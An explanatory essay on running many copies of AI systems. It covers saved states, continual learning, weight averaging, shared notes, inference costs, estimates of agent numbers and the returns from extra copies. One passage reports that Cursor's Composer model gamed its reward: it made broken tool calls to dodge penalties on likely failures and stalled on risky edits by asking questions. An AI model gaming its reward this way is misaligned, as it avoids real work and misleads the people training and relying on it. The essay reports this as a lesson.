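Sotala and Shulman suggest restarting tired uploads from a saved, rested state. The same remedy, which people lack, would work for an agent whose session has gone wrong.

Saving and restoring an agent's state also makes long jobs more reliable, provided that someone can test the work along the way. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right needs about 273 steps on average to complete a 100-step job correctly if the operator tests only the finished job and starts again after each failure. The average falls to about 111 if the operator saves and tests the state every ten steps and returns to the last good save after a failure. These figures assume that the tests catch every error and that the steps have no lasting effect on the outside world.

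Restoring a copy from a saved state erases everything it has learned since the save. An agent that had spent three months learning a firm's accounts would have to start again. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the copy has learned the background, but this also preserves any bad habits the copy has picked up, so the operator has to test it again.

Copies can also be reset specifically to make them forget. Shulman imagines two rival countries that let each other's inspectors in to enforce a treaty. If the inspectors were digital minds that regularly went back to a saved state, they could report violations without carrying military secrets home. He also warns that if workers' values never drift, a dictator could staff an entire army and police force with copies of one loyal mind.

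### Learning in the weights

An operator can store what a copy learns in notes or in its weights. Updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network's knowledge is spread throughout it, so the changes that store something new can overwrite something old. The human brain seems to avoid this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus and changing the neocortex more slowly.

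In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They tested whether the model could use this fact by asking, for example, whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

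When the training text repeated each fact in the same two forms, the finished model correctly answered only 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts. When the text expressed each fact in 24 different ways, the model answered 46 percent correctly. The improvement came from varying the examples of later facts, which helped the model retain earlier ones. Varying the examples of an earlier fact did not keep the model from forgetting it during later training.

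After the repetitive training, the typical fact that the model could no longer use at all had kept 69 percent of the increase in probability that training had given it. So some forgetting may be a failure to use what the weights still contain. Even so, losing more than half of 20 facts is a poor result for a worker expected to learn every day.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes several partial remedies, including mixing old examples into the new training, slowing changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. An IBM engineer quoted in the article thinks this may reduce forgetting but does not solve it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls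 catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton has a stake in the question because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continually. Continual backprop was designed for a related problem, in which a network that trains for a long time loses its ability to learn anything new. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that part of the network can still learn.

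A model may be able to learn on the job without changing its weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the view that a model could keep its first six months at work in its context. Kimi K3's context limit would allow about 8,400 tokens for each working day, which a single long document could use up, so context limits would have to grow a lot. There is also some evidence that storing experience in the weights works better. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that agents that updated their weights transferred more of what they learned to later tasks and forgot less than agents that only kept their experience in context, though they tested this on one adversarial task.

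### Averaging what copies learn

If weight updates can be made to work, copies have an advantage over people, because they might average their updates to directly share what each one learns. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Speech transfers information much more slowly. A person who speaks 150 words a minute, at perhaps 10 bits of information per word, conveys 25 bits per second. A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries four billion times as much. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since most of the bits in an updated weight file contain nothing new for the receiver, but the gap is so large that this makes little difference.

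The arithmetic is simple when copies share after every step. Suppose that K copies start with the same weights θ. Copy k studies its own data and calculates a gradient gₖ, which gives the direction in which its error rises fastest. It then moves a small distance η the other way:

θₖ = θ − η gₖ

The average of the new weights is

θ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

If K copies each study a different set of data and then average their updates, the result is exactly the step that one machine would have taken if it had studied all K sets itself. But it is one step based on more data, not K steps. A thousand copies that each read one book and then average their updates learn less than one copy that reads all 1,000 books in turn, taking a step after each. Larger steps can make up some of the difference, but only to a point.

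If the copies take many steps before they share, they calculate their later gradients from different weights, and the equality no longer holds. Whether averaging still works depends on how far apart the copies have moved. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v. Its task is to return the input unchanged, so uv should be 1.

| Copy A (u, v) | Copy B (u, v) | Average (u, v) | Output of the average for an input of 1 |
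|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0.909 | 0.9, 1.111 | 1, 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four copies do the task correctly. The copies in the upper row are close together and their average is off by only 1 percent, while those in the lower row have reached opposite solutions and their average is useless. A large network has far more ways to do the same job with different weights.

Copies can go a long time without sharing what they learn. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips trained separately for 500 steps at a time before combining their changes. The resulting language model was as good as one whose groups shared after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, sending 2 terabytes of weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link after every step would take 16 times as long as the step, while sending them every 500 steps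 would add only about 3 percent to the training time.

People have also merged models after training them separately. A 2022 method called model soups averages the weights of several versions of one image-recognition model, each fine-tuned with different settings. The resulting model is often more accurate than the best single version. But those versions started from the same weights and learned the same task. Merging copies that had spent a year in different professions would be a much harder test.

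Averaging the copies' changes would also dilute what each copy learns. If one copy in 1,000 learns an important fact on the job and the others learn nothing relevant to it, averaging keeps only a thousandth of the change, which would probably be too little to affect any answer. An engineer could instead add the changes together at full strength, but conflicting changes would also keep their full strength. Keeping the changes separate may not be enough to prevent these conflicts. O'Neill and colleagues tried a training method that pushed each fact's update into different directions from the earlier ones. The method cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7 percent, only slightly above the 44.4 percent without it.

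Small add-ons offer another route. A common technique, LoRA, trains two thin grids of numbers and adds their product to a layer's original weights, which stay fixed. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million original weights, while a typical add-on has 320,000. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) gives each simulated person its own add-on to one shared, frozen model. Such an add-on is a little like the skill modules that Sotala hoped minds could exchange, since any copy with the same base weights can load it. Loading several at once again raises the question of whether they interfere.

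### Sharing notes

Copies whose weights have diverged too far to average can still share what they have learned by writing it down, as people do. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this with an agent that handled 97 simulated conversations with bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule for future use and stored it in a memory that other agents could read. It attempted each conversation four times.

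When Mistral Large was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it was given the correct actions after a failure, its rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. Such corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Each model also improved when given the other's notes, Mistral by 22.4 percentage points and Claude by 6.6.

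The larger gains come partly from remembering answers, because the agents received the solution to a task before attempting that task again. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how much the notes would help with a new customer's problem. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. They cite earlier research in which one model's notes made another model perform worse than it did without notes, because the notes reflected the first model's habits as well as the task.

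Notes are slower than averaging weights and hold only what somebody can put into words, and a skilled worker often can't explain a skill well enough for a reader to acquire it. But an operator can read notes, correct them and delete the bad ones, which isn't easy to do with weights.

### Fixed copies or learning copies

Copies do not drift if their weights are fixed and they return to a saved state, but then they do not learn either. If they learn separately, they will diverge, and nobody has shown how to merge them reliably afterwards.

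| Arrangement | Do the copies stay alike? | What happens to one copy's lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, reset after each job | Yes | They are lost |
| Fixed weights, private notes | Less and less | They help only that copy |
| Fixed weights, shared notes | Mostly | Other copies can use whatever it wrote down |
| Each copy updates its own weights | No | They help that copy, which may forget older ones |
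| One central model learns and replaces all the copies | Yes, they change together | They reach every copy, if training picks them up |

Most chatbots have fixed weights between releases. As Transformer points out, telling a model that it did well in a conversation does not change them. However, at least one widely used product has adopted central learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was updating its Composer model in March 2026. The company collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, turned the users' reactions into rewards, adjusted all the weights, tested the result and released it. The cycle took about five hours.

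In a comparison involving real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Every copy received these modest gains, and no separately trained weights had to be merged, because the learning took place in one central model.

Central learning can spread bad habits as efficiently as good ones. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which its model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They expected editing to drop steeply if they didn't.

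Earlier safety tests may also no longer apply after an update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark results, security reviews and approvals all refer to one particular file. It proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the compressed file that its developer released. But the model's behaviour could still change, since the updates are meant to change what it knows. Cursor reran its tests before each release, which is practical for one central model, but if a million copies each learned separately, the operator would have a million models to test.

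## What each running copy costs

Running a million copies, whether to test them or put them to work, costs far more than storing them. Each extra instance needs fast memory, processors and electricity for as long as it runs, but it usually doesn't need another file because many instances can use the weights a machine has already loaded.

### One set of weights, many instances

To produce a token, the processors read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. The weights are the same for every instance, so the processors can read each weight once and use it for hundreds of instances. Each instance still needs its own computing time and working memory. Most of that memory holds cached intermediate results for the instance's text, which instances processing other text can't use.

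*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, illustrates how much memory copies save by sharing weights. It models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an AI model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so it could hold only 26 instances if each needed its own weights.

Now suppose that B instances share one set, and that each reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The rack spends 869 + 0.5B milliseconds moving data and 1.5B milliseconds on arithmetic. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds goes on reading the weights once for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes the same time however many instances there are. The chips can move data and calculate at once, so the total time in milliseconds is whichever is longer:

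t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

A single instance would take about 870 milliseconds, and 869 instances would all finish in about 1,300, so the rack would do 869 times as much work in about 1.5 times as long. Beyond 869 instances, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and every extra instance slows the others. Real racks are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated speed for arithmetic and 30 percent for moving data.

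Sharing the weights saves less when each instance has a long context. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the text. An agent with 262,000 tokens of context would need 9.2 gigabytes, and the caches of 54 such agents would together be as large as the weights. The chips also have to read an agent's whole cache for every token it generates. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second in reply to 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token requests.

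Agents tend to have long contexts. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85 percent of agents' tokens come from text the model has already processed, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Tom's Hardware). Reusing this text takes much less computation than processing it again, but the cache still takes up memory.

The price of an instance therefore depends on how many others share the machine. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that in October 2026 Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and would cost about $418,000 a year at that rate. Loading Kimi K2.6 would leave 140 gigabytes for caches.

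| Instances sharing the server | Context of each | Rent per instance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,000 tokens | $418,000 |
| 15 | 262,000 tokens | $28,000 |
| 444 | 9,000 tokens | $940 |

These figures assume that the caches can fill all the spare memory and that every instance always has work to do. With long contexts, up to fifteen instances can share one server for the same rent, but a sixteenth needs another server.

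### How many copies the training hardware could run

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies assumes that the developer would run them on the chips that trained the system. The 2022 calculation, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed for advanced AI partly by comparison with biology. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

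10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and expects the copies to earn money that would pay for more hardware. According to *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, 100 million systems as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

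The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the chips used for training could run 317 million copies. If it took three months, it must have used four times as many chips, which could run about 1.3 billion.

The estimated number of copies is proportional to the cost of training and inversely proportional to the cost of running each copy, so a tenfold error in either cost changes the estimate tenfold.

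| Assumption | Years of work |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 317 million |
| Running takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, Cotra's central estimate | 32 million |
| Training takes 10²⁹ operations, about what Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036 | 32 million |
| Both of these changes | 3.2 million |
| Each copy does 100 times as much computation per task | 3.2 million |
| Chips are only a quarter as efficient at running the model as at training it | 79 million |
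| Copies work nonstop, and a year of work means 40 hours a week | 1.3 billion |

Karnofsky chose figures that suit a system arriving around 2036, and points out that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger total. Under those assumptions, each copy takes ten times as much computation to run, but the computation needed for training rises by an even larger factor.

### Counting workers in tokens

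In October 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for hardware that already existed. It asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that GPT-5 could do. The answer depends on how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day and how many tokens equal a day of human work.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models generate a day. The first was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so that capacity could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method was based on ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for programmers' use of the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combined, the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

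Epoch AI first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how long people take to do software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full day's work. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

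Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. By comparison, the largest employer in the world has 2.1 million staff. But OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all.

Epoch AI also divided the computing power of OpenAI's hardware by that of a brain, which it estimated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A brain would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the hardware could run only about 100,000 brains. This is 70 times fewer than 7 million, although Epoch AI gives the difference as 500 times. Some of the gap arises because this method assumes brains run day and night, while the estimate of 7 million assumes eight-hour days. Counting eight-hour days here too would give about 350,000 brains, or 20 times fewer than 7 million.

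The rest of the gap suggests that GPT-5 does some work with fewer operations than a brain is thought to need. Its hour-long tasks take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a brain at 10¹⁵ per second would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Karnofsky assumes 10¹⁴ per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ an hour, which falls within GPT-5's range. So his figure for running a copy looks reasonable, at least for tasks that GPT-5 could do. His total is so much larger than Epoch AI's mainly because he imagines far more hardware. OpenAI's chips for running models would have needed about 270 years to perform 10³⁰ operations.

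### Counting agents by memory

By October 2026, Epoch AI had a newer estimate based on memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe how the method works:

1. Project how much of this memory suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many GB300s, Nvidia's newer chip, the memory could supply.
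3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session.

A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of memory, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips. If each chip ran ten agents, there would be 35 million agents. The million terabytes and ten agents per chip are invented round numbers. Epoch AI's own result, listed on its *Economic impact of AI* page, is 33 to 171 million agents running at once using the most capable models.

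Li and Bye then convert agents to full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours. The agents are therefore equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, equivalent to 8 billion full-time workers.

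The conversion counts only hours, though an agent may work faster than a person or do worse work. It also doesn't establish whether the output of so many similar agents would grow in proportion to their number. The estimate assumes that all the chips run agents. If their owners devoted 44 percent of them to running models, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did in 2025, there would be 15 to 75 million agents. Delays in building data centres could reduce the number further.

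Li and Bye estimate that if 20 percent of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Matching the lower revenue with the smaller number of agents, and the higher with the larger, gives a price of roughly $18 to $45 for each hour an agent runs. That is less than many engineers earn, but not negligible. On recent trends, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Li and Bye think there may be more agents than paying work for them.

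### When each copy has to think longer

All these estimates would be too high if each copy had to think for much longer than assumed. In early 2025, o3 cost $3,000 per task at its highest setting. At that price, a copy would be 30 to 60 times as expensive as a person who could do the task in an hour for $50 to $100.

The amount of computation a copy uses is also hard to predict. Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model could not predict its own use. In experiments at KAIST, a Korean university, an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once used less than half as much energy as repeated revision and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 percent. A copy that is very expensive to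 run may therefore be using an inefficient method.

Ordinary prices are now far below $3,000. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens of output and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. If these models needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did for an hour-long software task, the output would cost between 40 cents and $4 with Kimi and between $3 and $30 with GPT-5.5. The text the model reads costs extra.

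Once a model reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond, the test of hard science questions, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

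If the $3,000 task became cheaper at these rates, its price would fall as follows.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $600 | $120 |
| 10-fold | $300 | $30 |
| 13-fold | $231 | $18 |

More generally, if the first human-level system costs k times as much as a person and its price falls g-fold each year, it will match the person's cost after

ln k / ln g years

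A system that started out 100 times too expensive would become affordable in about 1.8 years if costs fell 13-fold a year, or 2.9 years if they fell 5-fold. The wait might be shorter, because Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest at first. The cost of a newly reached score drops by 66 percent per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is dropping by 32 percent per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

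The exact rate may not be reliable. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the researchers warn that developers may train models for the tests, and that real customers do not constantly switch to the cheapest model. The main data also cover only three years. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article says investors have been subsidising AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

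Another commenter expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because that price includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $4, checking it takes $25 worth of a person's time, and half of all attempts succeed. Each success then costs (4 + 25) / 0.5 = $58. If the agent becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, a success still costs about $51, because a person still has to check every attempt.

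Some work still needs checking. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The price per question on a science test is therefore an imperfect guide to the cost of a human-level worker.

### Cheaper tasks on scarce chips

Tasks have become cheaper even though chip rents have sometimes risen, because each task needs less and less time on a chip. Westenberg reports that Amazon's hourly price for an H100 rose by 15 percent between August and October 2026, even though the chip is four years old. If the rent rises by 15 percent while a chip gets through ten times as many tasks per hour, the cost per task still falls by 88.5 percent. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to more efficient algorithms as well as to better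 hardware and market forces.

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Peak capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Li's measure grew faster because it also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter for agents with long contexts and have improved a lot in Nvidia's recent designs.

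*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's findings, gives two reasons for caution. Measured performance on Kimi K3 was about half of what the model predicted for a GB300. Growth will probably also slow, because a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, while Nvidia's next design should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

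Memory is likely to stay scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that the manufacturer Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Lee explains that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as many silicon wafers per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times in its newest forms. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It concluded that large models would become more expensive to use and that everyday users would move to smaller ones.

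Developers are still far from running copies for almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At the H100 rent in the earlier table, $40 billion a year would pay for about 1.4 million instances of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts. Newer chips would run more instances for the same money, but Anthropic also has to pay for training and research from this budget.

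The owner of a human-level system would compete with other buyers for chips. It might outbid them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But as in Hanson's wage argument, the bidding would raise hardware prices and so limit the number of copies worth running.

Suppose the owner can run 1 million copies at first. If the computation per copy falls fivefold each year and the capacity of the owner's chips grows 3.4-fold, the owner can run 17 million copies after one year and 289 million after two. This assumes that the owner keeps running the same system. Developers have so far used much of their extra computing power for larger models and longer reasoning, and an owner who did the same would have fewer but more capable copies.

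## How much capability many copies add

Suppose an owner can afford to run 1,000 copies of a human-level system. If all of them repeat exactly the same run, they produce the same answer 1,000 times, and the last 999 only help confirm that no chip miscalculated. To get more from the copies, the owner has to give them different tasks or information, or let them make different random choices.

How much capability the copies add depends on what they do. They can split a job, make separate attempts at one problem, or give separate judgments for someone to average. A thousand copies splitting a job might do nearly a thousand times as much work as one, while a thousand averaged judgments might be about as informative as three independent ones.

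### Dividing the work

Sotala applies a 1967 formula, Amdahl's law, to digital minds. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job and one of them has to do the rest alone, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job would take one copy 100 days, and 95 days of that work could be divided among copies. A thousand copies would finish the divided part in a little over two hours. The other five days of work could not be divided, so the job would take about 5.1 days, a speed-up of 19.6 times. Adding more copies could never raise the speed-up above 20 times.

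| Share of the job that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 |

The part of a task that can't be divided among copies might be a chemical reaction, a client's decision, or a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Running one copy faster would shorten the reasoning, but not the reaction or the client's decision.

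The formula also leaves out the cost of coordination. Suppose that each copy takes up 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes, of one manager's time, and that the job has to wait for it. The number of days needed is then

5 + 95/n + 0.01n

The job is fastest with about 97 copies, when it takes seven days. Adding more copies slows it down, and with 1,000 it takes 15 days.

Sotala also gives John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people who get more computers often take on a larger problem instead of solving the old one sooner, and that mostly the shareable part of the work grows. If the part that can't be shared still takes five days, 1,000 copies can spend the other 95 days of a 100-day period doing 95,000 days' worth of shared work. They get through 950 times as much as one copy would in the same period. This applies to a law firm with thousands of unrelated contracts, but not to a drug company waiting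 for the result of one clinical trial.

### Trying many times

Copies can also attack the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 1 percent chance becomes 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300.

An average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts across a large set of problems. If it has a 1 percent chance on every problem, 300 attempts at each will solve about 95 percent of them. But if it has a 2 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, 300 attempts at each will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the rest, and going on to 3,000 will hardly help.

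Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the 300. A computer can do this for a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, and tests can do it fairly well for software. Few people could do it quickly for a business plan. If a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability e, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

If 1 percent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are right. More attempts do not change that share, but a checker that accepts only 0.1 percent of wrong answers raises it to 91 percent. So when success is rare, improving the checker can help more than adding copies.

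*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a group can lose without a way to check its answers. Fifteen different models answered multiple-choice questions, and for 98.4 percent of them, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the vote often produced a shared mistake.

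The 98.4 percent is weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because it counts every question that at least one model got right. If 15 people guessed at random on a question with four options, there would be a 98.7 percent chance that at least one of them picked the right answer.

### Averaging opinions

Without a checker, the owner can average the copies' judgments and hope that their errors cancel out. If the errors are equally large on average and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judgments is as precise as

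n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, every copy counts in full. When ρ is 1, as with exact replays, all of them together count as one. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 copies count as 3.3 opinions. Ten copies already count as 2.7, so the other 990 add very little.

The formula fits the prediction-market experiment, in which 40 agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters. That result implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. With that correlation, five agents are equivalent to 1.3 forecasters, so it isn't surprising that adding 35 more did not help.

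Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. At that average, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of similar models would count as at most 1.3. The correlation stayed as high when questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data were removed. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's errors, so a large crowd would count as between three and ten independent forecasters.

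Some of this correlation may come from unlikely outcomes rather than shared mistakes. If an event had a 20 percent chance and then happened, every good forecaster would have been wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from separate research, so the comparison between people and models is rough.

Models can choose the same wrong answer on a test, where unpredictable events cannot explain the agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the figure was 99.9 percent. More accurate models also made more similar errors. If that pattern continues, errors will vary less among better models.

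The pattern still held in June 2026, when Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, published *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. Toloka tested models on office tasks governed by company policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent.

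A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of answers is a poor measure of how alike two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question five times and compares all 25 pairs of answers. It counts the pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, then divides by the number of pairs in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer "B" three times and the right answer twice, while the other gives "B" twice, "C" twice and the right answer once. Six pairs share a wrong answer and 23 contain at least one error, so the score is 26 percent. An owner could use the same method to measure how varied a group of copies is.

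Even fully independent votes do not always help. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time is right 98 percent of the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 2 percent of the time. Adding voters makes the group more accurate on questions its members usually get right and less accurate on questions they usually get wrong.

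### Teams against a single agent

Copies can also talk to one another and take different roles, such as planner, worker and critic. Such teams have beaten a single agent in many experiments, but a team of five may use five times as much computation. To test whether the teamwork itself helps, researchers have to compare the team with a single agent that uses the same amount of computation.

*PACE* (2026) pools the results of published comparisons. In 358 comparisons between a team and a single agent that answered once, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points lower on average and were ahead in only 37 percent of cases. In another 360, where the single agent sampled several answers, the teams scored 5.1 points lower and were ahead in 24 percent. However, one study supplied about half of the first group, and that group's deficit shrinks to 1 point if every study counts equally. Read cautiously,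 these results suggest that teams make little difference on average and do not bring the large gains that people might expect from extra workers.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the right answer, Y everything that one agent has read, and Z the message that it sends to a colleague. If I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y gives about X, then

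I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A message between agents can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that made perfect use of everything it had read would therefore do at least as well as a team whose members had to pass messages. Real agents lose track of long texts, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams should become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team uses more computation.

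The tests used three families of models and questions that require several facts in sequence. With equal budgets for thinking, single agents matched or beat the teams. *PACE* breaks the result down by budget. At 100 tokens of thinking, the teams were 7.7 points ahead because the single agent's reasoning got cut off. They were 1.2 points behind at 500 tokens, and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

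*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team of a planner, a worker and a critic did no better than a single agent. An automated search tuned both for the tasks. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both scored 73.9 percent.

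Some evidence points the other way. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared teams of agents with one model whose repeated answers are put to a vote. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, agents that debated their answers scored 1.3 points higher than the vote with similar compute. A layered arrangement, in which later agents combine earlier agents' answers, scored 2.7 points higher. An agent that kept revising its own answer did worse than one that answered once. *PACE* cautions that the budgets in this experiment were only roughly equal.

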